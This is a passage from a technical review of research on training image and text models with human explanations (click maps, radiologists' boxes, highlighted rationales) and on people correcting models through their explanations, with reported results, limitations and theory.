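Between February and September 2017, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images. They mostly painted the faces of animals and the fronts of vehicles. Two players' maps of the same image had an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.18 for maps of two different images. The 200 most active players got a correct answer from the network in 53.64% of their earlier rounds and 53.61% of their later ones, so there was little sign that players had learned to paint whatever suited the network.

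The researchers then tested the maps on 120 other people, who had about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal. Participants reached their best accuracy when they could see the 6% of pixels that ClickMe players had painted most. With maps of where people's attention goes when they have no task, participants needed the full picture to reach it. This is good evidence that the clicks mark what people need to recognise an object. But the experiment tested only the maps and did not require anyone to understand a model.

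To use the maps in training, Linsley and colleagues added an attention module to ResNet-50, a standard image network. The module multiplies the network's internal activity by a learned map, which strengthens some regions and weakens others. An extra loss measures the distance between this map and the players' map. The next table gives the results on ClickMe images not used in training. A match of 100% means the network's map matched a player's map as well as two players' maps matched each other.

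| Training | Wrong first answers | Match with players' maps |
|---|---|---|
| Attention module, no human maps | 53.9% | 64% |
| Attention module, boxes around the painted area | 58.1% | 76% |
| Attention module, ClickMe maps | 49.3% | 89% |

Training on the boxes made the network's map more like the players' maps but made its answers worse, which fits the argument against filling a box. The gain in accuracy seems to come from the detail in the players' maps.

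Error rates were this high because the networks trained from scratch on only the ClickMe images. With the full ImageNet training set, where about 16% of the images had maps, ClickMe reduced the error rate only from 27.3% to 26.2%, and boxes made almost no difference. The benefit also depended on the attention module. When the researchers applied the maps directly to the internal activity of an ordinary ResNet-50, its match with the players fell from 44% to 31%.

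Linsley and colleagues call the resulting attention maps more interpretable. One measure was how much the maps overlapped with outlines of animals and vehicles in COCO photographs. This overlap rose from 0.03 to 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match. So "more interpretable" here means that the maps agreed more closely with the outlines people had drawn. The study measured accuracy and this agreement, but not whether people understood the network better.

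### Are more accurate networks less like people?

Four years later, part of the same group used the ClickMe maps to examine 84 existing networks. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) correlated each network's input gradients with the players' maps, again setting agreement between people at 100%. The highest agreement was 38%. Among the most accurate networks, agreement fell as accuracy rose, and the most accurate network, at 85.8%, had 22% agreement with people. Because players tended to paint near the centre, the researchers also used the average ClickMe map as a prediction for every image. Only 42 of the 84 networks predicted the players' maps better than this average did.

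Their remedy, the neural harmonizer, adds an explanation loss to ordinary training:

λ₁ Σᵢ ‖ z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺ ‖ + cross-entropy + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

Here g is the network's input-gradient map and φ is the human map. Pᵢ blurs and shrinks a map to the i-th of several sizes, so the two maps have to match in broad layout as well as fine detail. The function z shifts and rescales each map to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ⁺ keeps only the values above average. The other two terms are the prediction error and the usual penalty on large parameters.

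After rescaling, the loss depends on which regions have the largest gradients and no longer on the absolute size of those gradients. This removes the obstacle that had led Ross and colleagues to penalise only irrelevant features. Images without a human map contribute only to the prediction error.

Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way. The largest change was in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Its agreement with the players rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4%. Two of the other networks improved similarly, while the fourth agreed with the players much more but was only slightly more accurate.

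A separate experiment with 199 people gives better evidence that the network itself changed than the agreement scores do, because those scores use the same kind of map as the training loss. Participants had to decide quickly whether a picture contained an animal when only some of its important pixels were visible, and the networks classified the same partial pictures. As more pixels appeared, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose in a more human-like way than the ordinary transformer's, although the training loss was not designed to produce this. The study measured accuracy, agreement with people's maps and similarity to people's decisions, but it did not test whether those people could predict what a network would do.

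Accuracy improved here, whereas it usually fell slightly in the work of Rao and colleagues. One possible reason is that a click map gives more information than a box about which parts of an object are useful. Dataset size may also matter, since ClickMe covers nearly 200,000 images. Fel and colleagues suggest that transformers benefit most because they have a weaker built-in tendency to look for local patterns.

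### Radiologists' boxes on chest X-rays

Boxes are a natural choice in medicine, where an expert's time is expensive and exact outlines take longer to draw. But like boxes on photographs, they include areas outside the target. A model trained to fill a box around a lung lesion will therefore learn to spread its evidence over healthy tissue.

Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, used VinDr-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays on which radiologists have drawn boxes around abnormalities. They trained separate networks to detect each of seven findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The explanation loss was the share of the hottest half of the Grad-CAM map that lay outside the boxes. For each finding, they tested seven ways of computing the Grad-CAM map, plus ordinary training, at four settings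 each, for a total of 224 models.

Median accuracy stayed about the same however much weight the loss was given. Average accuracy fell a little at higher weights and results varied more, so accuracy must have dropped on some tasks. As the weight increased, a larger share of the heat fell inside the boxes, but the heat reached fewer of them, counting a box as reached if at least 1% of its pixels were hot. Maps from ordinary training reached many boxes because they spread over so much of the chest that they touched nearly everything. A developer who wants every suspicious site flagged would therefore choose a lower weight than one who wants a map with little clutter.

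An X-ray often shows several abnormalities. If the boxes for all of them are pooled, a model's heat map for an enlarged heart can score well by highlighting a scar in the lung. In a follow-up, *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) gave each of 14 findings its own heat map and compared it only with the boxes for that finding. The loss is again the share of the strong heat that falls outside those boxes. They average it within each finding and then across findings, so that common findings don't dominate.

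The experiments used 12,000 images for training and 1,500 for testing, with four network designs and eleven loss strengths. This table compares ordinary training with training at the highest loss strength.

| Network | F1 without guidance | F1 with guidance | Heat inside the right boxes, without | Heat inside the right boxes, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.690 | 0.692 | 14.0% | 62.5% |
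| ViT-B/16 | 0.617 | 0.654 | 5.2% | 55.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.632 | 0.618 | 6.0% | 40.3% |
| Swin-B | 0.683 | 0.699 | 9.5% | 57.0% |

The changes in agreement are far too large to be chance, but the changes in F1 may well be due to chance. The researchers trained each model only once, and F1 varied by about 0.02 to 0.04 between guided settings of the same network. It is safer to conclude that guidance did little harm to F1 than that it improved it. Most of the gain in agreement came at the weakest setting, where the share for EfficientNet-B1 had already reached 55.3%.

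Guidance worked worst on very small findings. A box smaller than a single cell of the Grad-CAM map can get a score near zero even when the heat is close to the right spot. The first study recommended basing Grad-CAM maps on the difference between the "disease" and "no disease" scores, because maps based on the disease score alone were weak and unstable. The follow-up used each finding's own score and still got large gains, so the best choice probably depends on the set-up.

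Both studies measured accuracy and agreement with radiologists' boxes. Faruqui and Dubey point out that Grad-CAM was used in both training and evaluation, so the results do not establish that the networks now rely on the right tissue. Neither study tested whether the new maps were more useful to radiologists.

### Deleting the highlighted words

In text, people mark a rationale by highlighting words or phrases. One of the earliest ways to train on such highlights does not involve a heat map at all. In 2007, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko worked with film reviews in which an annotator had labelled each review as positive or negative and highlighted the phrases that justified the label. For each highlighted phrase, a program makes a contrast example, which is the same review without that phrase. The model should then be less sure of the label. For a linear model with weights w, a positive review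 x and its contrast example v, the training condition is

w·x − w·v ≥ μ

where μ is a margin that the developers choose, and the model pays a penalty when it misses the margin. If "a superb cast" is one of the reasons for a positive label, removing it has to lower the score by at least μ.

Because the condition applies directly to the model's output, the model can't meet it by producing a more agreeable heat map, which is an advantage over supervising an explanation. But the condition only requires the highlighted phrases to matter, so the model can still use other words. The researchers tested whether the classifier became more accurate, not whether readers understood it better.

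Later work used word deletion to measure rationales. Sufficiency compares the model's probability for the right label on the full text with its probability on the rationale alone. If the probability is 0.9 on the full text and 0.85 on the rationale, the difference is only 0.05, and the rationale is nearly sufficient. Comprehensiveness measures how far the probability drops when the researcher removes the rationale from the text.

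### Supervising attention

With neural language models, researchers more often train the attention weights that the model uses to combine words. They turn the highlights into a mask a, with a 1 for each highlighted word and a 0 for the rest, and add a second term to the loss:

L = L_task(y, ŷ) + L_attention(a, â)

The first term is the usual prediction error, and the second measures the distance between the mask and the model's attention weights â. People need to highlight only the training texts, since the finished model works on text without highlights.

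This target has much the same problem as a filled box. Attention weights normally add up to 1 across a text, so with the usual cross-entropy loss the second term is lowest when all the highlighted words get equal attention. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) gives an example from a film review, where the rationale is "the greatest family-oriented". A model trained to match that rationale should pay as much attention to "the" as to "greatest".

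Annotators rarely highlight exactly the same words, so one approach is to average their marks. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) built a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts for this kind of training. Annotators classified each post as hateful, offensive or normal, named the community it targeted and highlighted the words behind their decision. According to *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), training then uses the average of the annotators' highlights as the target for attention, so a word that two of three annotators marked gets a higher target than a word that only one marked.

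Mathew and colleagues evaluated models on classification, on bias against the targeted communities, and on the plausibility and faithfulness of their explanations. They measured plausibility by agreement with the annotators' highlights. Models that classified posts well did not necessarily have plausible or faithful explanations, but training on the highlights helped reduce unintended bias. The study did not test whether moderators or other readers understood the models better.

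Problems with the labels limit how much accuracy can show. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that a model with supervised attention disagreed with the HateXplain label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed these posts and found problems with the label in 335, including posts labelled "normal" that insulted people for their identity. They reviewed only posts where the model and the label disagreed, so this is not an error rate for the whole dataset. But those 335 posts are 17% of the test set, which is a lot when comparing models that differ by one or two points.

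### Do highlighted words reliably help?

The evidence was already mixed before 2025. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) notes that gains can be hard to achieve even with thousands of explanations. In their review of later work, Kamp and colleagues cite one study that found improvements of 0.4% to 3% on three tasks, another that found gains in judging whether one sentence follows from another, and others that found little or no benefit. These studies used different models, tasks and methods, so it was hard to tell why their results differed.

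Kamp and colleagues therefore ran the same test on six datasets, which they divided into 14 tasks. They trained four language models of similar size (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) with and without supervised attention, three times each, and compared their F1 scores on new texts.

Supervised attention raised average F1 in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task. Many of these gains were small enough that they could be due to chance. The researchers calculated an uncertainty range for each gain and counted the gain as consistent if the whole range was above zero. 83% of BERT's gains were consistent, compared with 43% for Pythia, 25% for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo. These ranges are rough because each combination was run only three times.

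Training on highlights helped most clearly when BERT had to recognise arguments about topics that were missing from its training data. Its F1 rose by 14%, from 0.69 to about 0.79, close to its score on familiar topics (about 0.82). The other three models all got worse on the same task. Highlights may have helped BERT by making it rely less on the vocabulary of a particular topic, such as the minimum wage, which is no use when the topic changes, but that doesn't explain why the other models got worse.

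On HateXplain, ModernBERT gained the most. Its F1 rose by 22%, from 0.50 to about 0.61, but this was still lower than BERT's score without any highlights (0.66). The test also compared a mask containing every word that any annotator had highlighted with one containing only the words that all of them had highlighted. The larger mask gave equal or better results for three of the models and practically the same result for the fourth, so words that annotators disagree about can still be useful.

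On e-SNLI, where models judge how two sentences relate, highlights made no difference or slightly hurt performance. The dataset has about 549,000 labelled training examples, so the highlights may have added little.

The average over 14 tasks should be interpreted with care because eight of them are about grammar or names. In one, the model has to say whether a sentence mentions a person, and the "rationale" is the name. The researchers reused existing word labels for these rationales, rather than having people highlight reasons for a decision. BERT scored above 0.83 on all eight tasks without training on rationales, which left little room for improvement. In this comparison, only HateXplain and e-SNLI have highlights that people made specifically to explain a label.

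Kamp and colleagues suggest two reasons why highlights may fail to help. The model may already rely on the same words, which would make the extra loss redundant. Or the highlights may steer it away from shortcuts that had been raising its score, much as an image model can score well by relying on people and bicycles appearing together in photographs. The two cases call for opposite responses from a developer, because the highlights are a waste of money in the first, while the model may be better than its score indicates in the second. A developer cannot tell which case applies from F1 on texts similar to the training data.

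Sufficiency, which measures how well a rationale alone supports the label, did not reliably predict which highlights were worth collecting. The researchers had assumed that a rationale with enough information to support the label would also be good training material, but across datasets the relation was weak and could easily have been chance, even for BERT. For individual texts, the models tended to do better when the rationale alone was much less convincing than the full text, the opposite of what the researchers had hoped. This is partly because, in a task with two labels, the right label's probability can be more than 0.5 lower with the rationale alone than with the full text only if the full text gives that label a probability above 0.5, which makes the prediction correct. For now, a developer who wants to know whether highlights will help has to collect some, train the model with and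 without them, and compare the results on texts from a different source.

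## How can a person correct a model by correcting its explanations?

In explanatory interactive learning, people correct a trained model's explanations after seeing them, rather than drawing boxes or highlighting words before training. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) introduced an early method of this kind, CAIPI, which uses LIME to explain predictions.

### One round of CAIPI

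CAIPI builds on active learning, in which a program chooses examples for a person to label, often those where the model is least certain. Ordinary active learning shows the person only the example, but CAIPI also shows the model's prediction and an explanation of it.

Suppose a model sorts messages into "atheism" and "Christianity", as in the test by Ross and colleagues. One round could go as follows, with a made-up message and made-up numbers:

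1. The program chooses an unlabelled message, "Our church holds a service on Thursday at 13:00". The model gives it a probability of 0.56 for Christianity, closer to 0.5 than for any other message.
2. The model's prediction is therefore "Christianity".
3. LIME, limited to four words, gives weights of 0.20 for "church", 0.16 for "13", 0.11 for "service" and 0.07 for "Thursday".
4. The person confirms the label but marks "13" and "Thursday" as irrelevant.
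5. For each irrelevant word, the program makes c copies of the message in which only that word changes. If c is 2, it makes four copies: two with the service at 11:00 or 18:00, and two with it on Monday or Friday. All four keep the label "Christianity".
6. The program adds the message and the four copies, called counterexamples, to the labelled data and trains the model again.

The next round starts with the new model. The process ends when the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

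People have to mark features only when the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong. If both are right, they do nothing. If the prediction is wrong, they supply the correct label, and Teso and Kersting assume the explanation must be wrong too.

### Why counterexamples work

Counterexamples turn a correction into ordinary training data. In the earlier example with a real feature and a decoy, models with weights (1, 3) and (4, 0) had the same cross-entropy (0.018) at (1, 1). If a person marks the decoy as irrelevant, changing its sign and keeping the label gives the counterexample (1, −1). On this input, the first model's cross-entropy is 2.13 and the second's is still 0.018, so ordinary training favours the second model, which ignores the decoy. The method needs no gradient penalty, so it also works for models without usable gradients, such as random forests.

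The choice of new value for the irrelevant feature matters. Teso and Kersting allow a random value, an alternative value, or a value from another training example with the same label. The last option fails when a shortcut is perfect. In the two-feature data, all examples of a class have the same decoy value, so the "counterexample" would be identical to the original.

In an experiment on pictures of clothing with a misleading patch in one corner, a network trained without corrections scored 48% on test images. It scored 82% with one counterexample for every training image and 85% with three or five. A gradient penalty also scored 85%, but without the extra data, whereas five counterexamples per image make the training set six times as large. The researchers corrected all the images at once, so the experiment had no rounds of interaction.

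A correction can help only if the model can represent the intended rule. Teso and Kersting showed this with support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin, on the small colour images from the earlier mask experiments, where either the corners or the top row gives the answer. Corrections moved a version that tends to use few features towards whichever rule the feedback supported, but had little effect on a version that spreads its weights over many features.

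They also ran CAIPI on the atheism and Christianity messages. With corrections, the explanations matched a list of relevant words more closely throughout training. But a statistical procedure had chosen that list, about a fifth of the vocabulary, and no person had judged whether the words were good reasons. In all of these experiments, a program simulated the user and gave complete, correct feedback.

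### Leaves on a background that gave the answer away

Real experts took part, at least at the start, in a study of sugar beet leaves, *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons by interacting* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020). The researchers cut small discs from healthy leaves and from leaves they had infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot. They laid the discs on agar, a nutrient gel, and took ordinary colour images and hyperspectral ones, which record many more wavelengths, including some invisible to people. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

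A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached a balanced accuracy of 99%, which was suspiciously high for a difficult task. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 50%.) Grad-CAM heat maps showed that the network relied on the leaf when it classified a sample as healthy, but on the agar when it classified one as infected, even if the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar around infected leaves reflected light differently, but this difference would be of no use in a field.

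A plant physiologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. That single judgment was enough to define a mask for every image, separating leaf tissue from everything else. The researchers then retrained the network with a gradient penalty on its last convolutional layer. They call the interaction simulated because the expert did not go through the images one at a time and watch the model improve.

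After retraining, the heat maps for infected samples often highlighted the leaf spots, which the first network had made little use of. All the available test images had the same telltale agar, so the researchers also replaced the background with a uniform filler. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the hyperspectral network.

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
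| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with the average background value | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average value of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

With the second filler, the original network did no better than chance. These results are better evidence that the model changed than the heat maps are, because the penalty acted on the same layer that Grad-CAM uses. They also make the fall from 99% to 95% less worrying, since part of the original score came from the agar. The corrected network still did worse on the altered images than on the originals, either because it still partly relied on the background or because the altered images looked unnatural.

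The correction was less successful for the colour images. Accuracy fell only from 89% to 87%, but the network still relied partly on the background under every setting the researchers tried. The corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range, which the colour images lack. A network penalised for using a shortcut has little else to use when the legitimate evidence is weak.

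In a test on photographs of animals and buses, the shortcut was a source tag in the corner of horse pictures. After correction, the heat maps no longer highlighted the tag, and accuracy fell from 78% to 73%.

### Should developers change the loss or the data?

Friedrich and colleagues divide explanatory interactive learning into four steps: selecting examples, explaining the predictions, obtaining feedback and revising the model. Methods can differ at any step, and changing one step may improve one result but worsen another. Of the six methods they compared, five add a term to the loss, and the sixth, CAIPI, adds counterexamples to the training data.

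On the two datasets with planted patches, counterexamples scored 98.9% for digits and 87.7% for clothing, about the same as the input-gradient penalty. The results were quite different on ISIC19, a collection of skin-lesion photographs. The next table shows accuracy and the share of each kind of explanation that fell on the misleading region. A lower share is better.

| Method | Accuracy | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
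|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.4% | 33.2% | 35.2% | 63.6% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 88.1% | 16.6% | 27.4% | 58.9% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 88.4% | 11.9% | 0.9% | 34.7% |
| Influence-function penalty | 80.3% | 17.2% | 28.5% | 58.0% |
| Contextual-decomposition penalty | 87.9% | 25.5% | 5.4% | 67.4% |
| HINT (reward for the right region) | 87.7% | 31.1% | 22.0% | 60.9% |
| Counterexamples | 87.5% | 32.7% | 36.6% | 61.5% |

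The Grad-CAM penalty did best on all three kinds of explanation, including the two it was not designed to improve, and did not reduce accuracy. Counterexamples had almost no effect. The paper says that every method reduced the misleading share on every dataset, but its figures show small increases for counterexamples under Grad-CAM and for contextual decomposition under LIME.

Accuracy cannot show which method worked, because no version of the skin-lesion data lacked the misleading regions. Developers with similar data would do better to try several methods and check each with an explanation that was not used in training.

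The comparison also leaves out much of what makes the process interactive. Every method received randomly selected examples, so the results don't show whether people's corrections are more useful on examples where a model is uncertain.

### When the heat map is already in the right place

CAIPI's assumption that a wrong prediction has a wrong explanation does not always hold. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) trained a network on coloured digits like those used by Rieger and colleagues. It scored 100% in training and 23% in the test. It mistook a 0 for a 9 because the 0 had the colour of the training 9s, but the heat map still highlighted the 0. A person would find nothing to correct in this map, since the network should be using the digit. Masking the digit to hide its colour would also hide its shape.

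The same thing happens in scenes with several objects. Suppose an image belongs to a class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder, but all the large cubes in the training images are grey. The heat map highlights the cube whether the network has learned "large cube" or "grey cube". The useful correction is "never use colour", which can't be expressed as a set of pixels.

Stammer and colleagues built a two-part model to make that correction possible. The first part converts an image into a table with a row for each object and columns for properties such as size, shape, material and colour. The second predicts the class from the table. An explanation can then score each entry in the table using integrated gradients, which add up the gradient as an entry goes from zero to its actual value. If "grey" has a high score, a person can see the fault and mark the colour columns as irrelevant.

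The explanation loss combines feedback on the image with feedback on the table:

L_expl = λ Σᵢ r(Aᵢᵛ, êᵢʰ) + (1 − λ) Σᵢ r(Aᵢˢ, êᵢᵍ)

For image i, Aᵢᵛ is a mask over the pixels and êᵢʰ is the heat map, while Aᵢˢ is a mask over the table and êᵢᵍ holds the scores of its entries. The function r measures disagreement and can be the penalty of Ross and colleagues or the reward used in HINT. The parameter λ balances the two kinds of feedback.

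A correction to the table can apply to one image, to all images of a class or to the whole dataset. A single instruction is therefore enough to tell the model never to use colour. With pixel masks, a person would have to draw on each image separately, and the masks still would not express that rule.

The researchers tested the method on CLEVR-Hans, two datasets of 13,500 and 31,500 scenes in which the shortcuts occupy the same pixels as the useful features. They report that explanations of the table revealed shortcuts that heat maps could not, and that feedback on the table stopped the model from focusing on them. The experiments also showed that a model can still rely on shortcuts when every column in its table has a sensible name, so developers need to check the scores too.

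This approach limits people to the properties in the table. It works well for cubes and cylinders, which differ in a few obvious ways. It would be harder to apply to skin lesions or leaf discs, where someone would first have to choose the columns and train the first part of the model to fill them in correctly.

### Editing the explanation itself

In the methods so far, people mark what is wrong and the training procedure determines how the model changes. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets people rewrite the explanation, which then becomes the starting point for a new model. Its system, CoExplain, shows a neural network's behaviour as a decision tree. Each step compares one property with a threshold, such as "Is age at least 40?", and the answer leads to another question or to a prediction.

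The tree that people first see is an approximation, trained to reproduce the network's predictions. It agreed with the network in about 97% of cases. When someone edits the tree, however, the system converts it directly into a network with the same structure. Each question becomes a pair of units, one for "yes" and one for "no". For two conditions that must both hold, with values p and q, the next unit computes

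max(0, p + q − 1)

This is 1 when both conditions are true and 0 otherwise. The system replaces the abrupt yes-or-no steps with smooth ones so that the network can be trained.

People can then ask for two kinds of improvement. The first adjusts only the thresholds, for example by changing an age limit from 38 to 40. The second can also add, remove or rearrange questions. Two sliders control how closely the new tree should match the person's version in its predictions and its structure. They do this by changing the weights of two extra terms in the loss.

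The main study had 43 participants, all from a university. Fifteen could only read the tree, fourteen could edit it by hand, and fourteen could edit it with CoExplain's suggestions. For each of three topics (income, house prices and heart disease), the researchers taught participants a guideline rule based on one part of the data and trained the original model on another part, so the model was bound to disagree with what participants had learned. Participants predicted the model's output on 20 cases, first without seeing the tree and then with it.

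| Task | Read only, without → with tree | Edit by hand, without → with tree | CoExplain, without → with tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6% → 77.1% | 80.6% → 87.5% | 81.4% → 91.9% |
| House prices | 61.6% → 61.9% | 82.5% → 89.6% | 80.6% → 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5% → 74.4% | 89.2% → 92.8% | 84.4% → 93.9% |

People who could edit the model were much better at predicting it, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the known tendency of people to remember material better when they produce it themselves. The comparison can't isolate that effect, because the read-only group had to predict a model that conflicted with their training, while the others could change the model until it followed their own rules. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." The study shows that people can predict a model they have rewritten, but not how much editing would help them understand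 a model that stayed the same.

Editing also reduced accuracy on data like the original model's training data. The unedited model scored 78.9%, compared with 59.8% for models edited by hand and 69.9% for those edited with CoExplain. On data that matched the guideline rules, the unedited model averaged 49.5%, hand-edited models 71.4% and CoExplain models 75.7%, though the overall effect of the editing method was not statistically significant. An edit therefore improves the model only if the knowledge behind it is correct. Most participants had no medical training, and if someone edits a model to match a mistaken belief about heart disease, its predictions about patients will be wrong even though that person can easily anticipate them.

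### What correction asks of people

Participants took an average of 7.2 minutes and 14 changes per task to edit a tree by hand, compared with 3.4 minutes and 9 changes with CoExplain. Chen and colleagues had earlier studied 14 people who had no such help. These participants knew which properties should matter, but they struggled to choose thresholds and found repeated revision tedious. Some gave up on small changes and started again. Most also preferred a rule that made sense to them over a more accurate one that did not.

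Teso and Kersting warn that a model that has seen little data can produce very poor explanations, which may draw people's attention to the wrong parts of an example just when their feedback matters most. They suggest hiding the explanations for the first few rounds.

The explanations people see in these rounds also affect their confidence in the model. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three simulated training sessions with the same images, predictions and labels. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the system had learned the correct rule. The share rose to 65% when the explanations came to highlight the right pixels and fell to 12% when they did not. In a larger study of the same kind, with 106 participants divided into three groups, Schramowski and colleagues found that people still distrusted a model with wrong explanations even when its predictions had become perfect.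 Such distrust is appropriate if the explanations are faithful. In both studies, however, participants only watched and could not correct anything.

Correcting a model may lower people's trust in it. In a 2020 study by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, people who could correct a model trusted it less and thought it less accurate. A 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a model succeed first relied on it too much and made more mistakes of their own, while those who saw it fail first underestimated it. If this also happens when people correct a model, the quality of their feedback would depend on which examples they see first.

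Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, point out that participants in the 2021 study chose what to inspect and could not correct the model. The researchers ran two experiments closer to a real correction task. Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where an image classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier did not exist, so the researchers could decide when it would be wrong.

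The first experiment had 359 participants, who each checked 40 images. The box was right 60% of the time overall. For one group, this rate rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second; for another, it fell from 80% to 40%; and for a third, it stayed at 60%. Participants' own boxes covered an average of 76% of the face in the first two groups and 75% in the third, so the order made almost no difference to the quality of their feedback.

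The order in which participants saw the model's errors had one clear effect. When a box was in the wrong place and the image was difficult, the final boxes of participants who had seen most of the errors early overlapped the model's box by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Early errors seem to have made people slightly less willing to accept the model's answer, which helped here because the answer was wrong. The three groups rated the model's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically.

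In the second experiment, 354 participants completed two sessions of 40 images and were led to believe that their feedback had updated the model in between. The box was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time in the first session, depending on the group, and 60% for everyone in the second. In the second session, all three groups covered an average of 78% of the face, and their agreement with the model and trust in it did not differ significantly. For misplaced boxes, coverage differed slightly, from 68% to 70%, which may be chance.

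The difficulty of the images mattered far more than their order. In the first experiment, participants covered 88% of the face on easy images and 62% on difficult ones. They also did worse when the model's box was wrong (69%) than when it was right (80%), and training depends on their corrections to the wrong boxes. Developers therefore have more to gain from allowing extra time or collecting several opinions on hard examples than from shuffling the images. However, finding a face requires no expertise, and experts who judge heat maps of leaves or lungs may respond differently to a run of early errors.

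### What theory guarantees

We can't tell from these experiments how many corrections will be enough. Mathematicians have studied the question in a simplified setting called discriminative feature feedback. In each round, the learner (an algorithm) predicts the label of a new example and explains the prediction by pointing to an earlier example with that label. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label and names a feature that separates the two examples. For instance, the learner labels a picture "zebra" and points to an earlier picture of a zebra. The teacher replies that the new picture shows a horse, because the animal has no stripes.

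In *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) assume that the learner knows a set of possible teachers and that the real teacher is one of them. They define a number d for each such set and prove that some deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes, whatever the order of the examples, and that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer.

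They also give a case in which feature feedback reduces the number of mistakes from unlimited to at most one. Each example is an infinite list of yes-or-no properties, and its label is the value of one of them, but the learner doesn't know which. From labels alone, infinitely many properties always remain possible, and an opponent who chooses the examples can force a mistake in every round. With feature feedback, the learner answers "no" until its first mistake, each time pointing to an example in which every property is "no". The teacher then names the property that decides the label, and the learner makes no further mistakes.

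The result depends on the teacher naming exactly the right property. Bar Oz and colleagues show that if the teacher's "feature" only identifies the new example, the learner gains nothing over labels alone. In a more ordinary case between these extremes, there are R groups of examples, each defined by at most M features, and everything else has a default label. Then d is at most R × M. With five groups and three features each, the learner would make at most 15 mistakes.

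Teachers also make errors. If up to k rounds contain wrong feedback, a simple method guarantees at most

(k + 1)d + k

mistakes. The method runs the best learner and restarts it whenever it makes d + 1 mistakes. With correct feedback, it could have made only d, so each restart means that there was at least one error by the teacher. There can be at most k restarts, which account for k(d + 1) mistakes, and the final run adds at most d more. When d is 10, for example, five errors by the teacher raise the limit from 10 mistakes to 65.

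For some sets of teachers, no learner can do much better, even if it makes random choices. Bar Oz and colleagues construct a case where the learner has to use the same earlier example as an explanation d times before the features provide any information about the rule. If the teacher mislabeled that example, all d rounds are wasted because the learner can't detect the error sooner. With labels alone, the number of extra mistakes per teacher error approaches one as errors accumulate. Correct features can therefore speed up learning, but relying on features can also make learning more vulnerable to the teacher's errors.

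These limits apply to a learner that keeps track of every teacher consistent with the feedback so far, which is very different from retraining a neural network on counterexamples. They are also limits on the number of wrong predictions, whereas CAIPI collects feature corrections mainly when the prediction is right. Even within the theory, the effect of bad feedback varies. If the examples fall into m groups and a single feature can separate any two groups with different labels, a known algorithm makes on the order of m² + mk mistakes, far fewer than the general limit when there are many errors. Researchers don't yet know which properties make a problem this tolerant of bad feedback.

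## Can a model be optimised for how easily people follow it?

A model that uses only sensible features can still be too complicated to follow. Developers usually address this by limiting a proxy for readability that a computer can calculate, such as the number of questions in a decision tree. But the proxy may not match what people find useful. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) cites a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. It proposes instead timing people as they work out a model's output, and searching for an accurate model for which they can do this quickly.

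### Turning response times into a score

The search looks for the model M with the highest value of

p(X | M) · p(M)

where X is the data. The likelihood, p(X | M), is high when the model fits the data. The prior, p(M), normally expresses an assumption made before seeing the data, for instance that extreme parameter values are unlikely. Lage and colleagues use it to express how easily people can follow the model.

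Their likelihood tolerates a certain amount of error:

p(X | M) = (1/Z) · exp(−C · s(u))

Here u is the error rate, Z is a scaling constant and C sets how heavily errors count. The penalty s(u) has three parts:

- s(u) = 0 when u ≤ (1 − β)ε
- s(u) = (u − (1 − β)ε)² / 4βε when u is between (1 − β)ε and (1 + β)ε
- s(u) = u − ε when u ≥ (1 + β)ε

The settings ε and β determine where the penalty starts and how gradually it grows. In practice, the researchers discarded every model with an error rate above (1 − β)ε. The remaining models all had the same likelihood, so the choice between them depended only on the prior.

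The prior comes from a human-interpretability score (HIS) for each input x:

HIS(x, M) = max-RT − mean-RT(x, M), or 0 if mean-RT is above max-RT

p(M) ∝ ∫ HIS(x, M) p(x) dx ≈ (1/N) Σₙ HIS(xₙ, M)

Mean-RT is the average time people take to work out which label the model gives to x, and max-RT is a cap that excludes extreme times. The integral averages the score over all inputs, and the sum estimates that average from a sample of N inputs. In an invented example, if the cap is 60 seconds and people need 20 seconds for one input and 30 for another, the scores are 60 − 20 = 40 and 60 − 30 = 30, which average 35.

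A wrong guess after three seconds would score 57, so researchers have to check accuracy separately.

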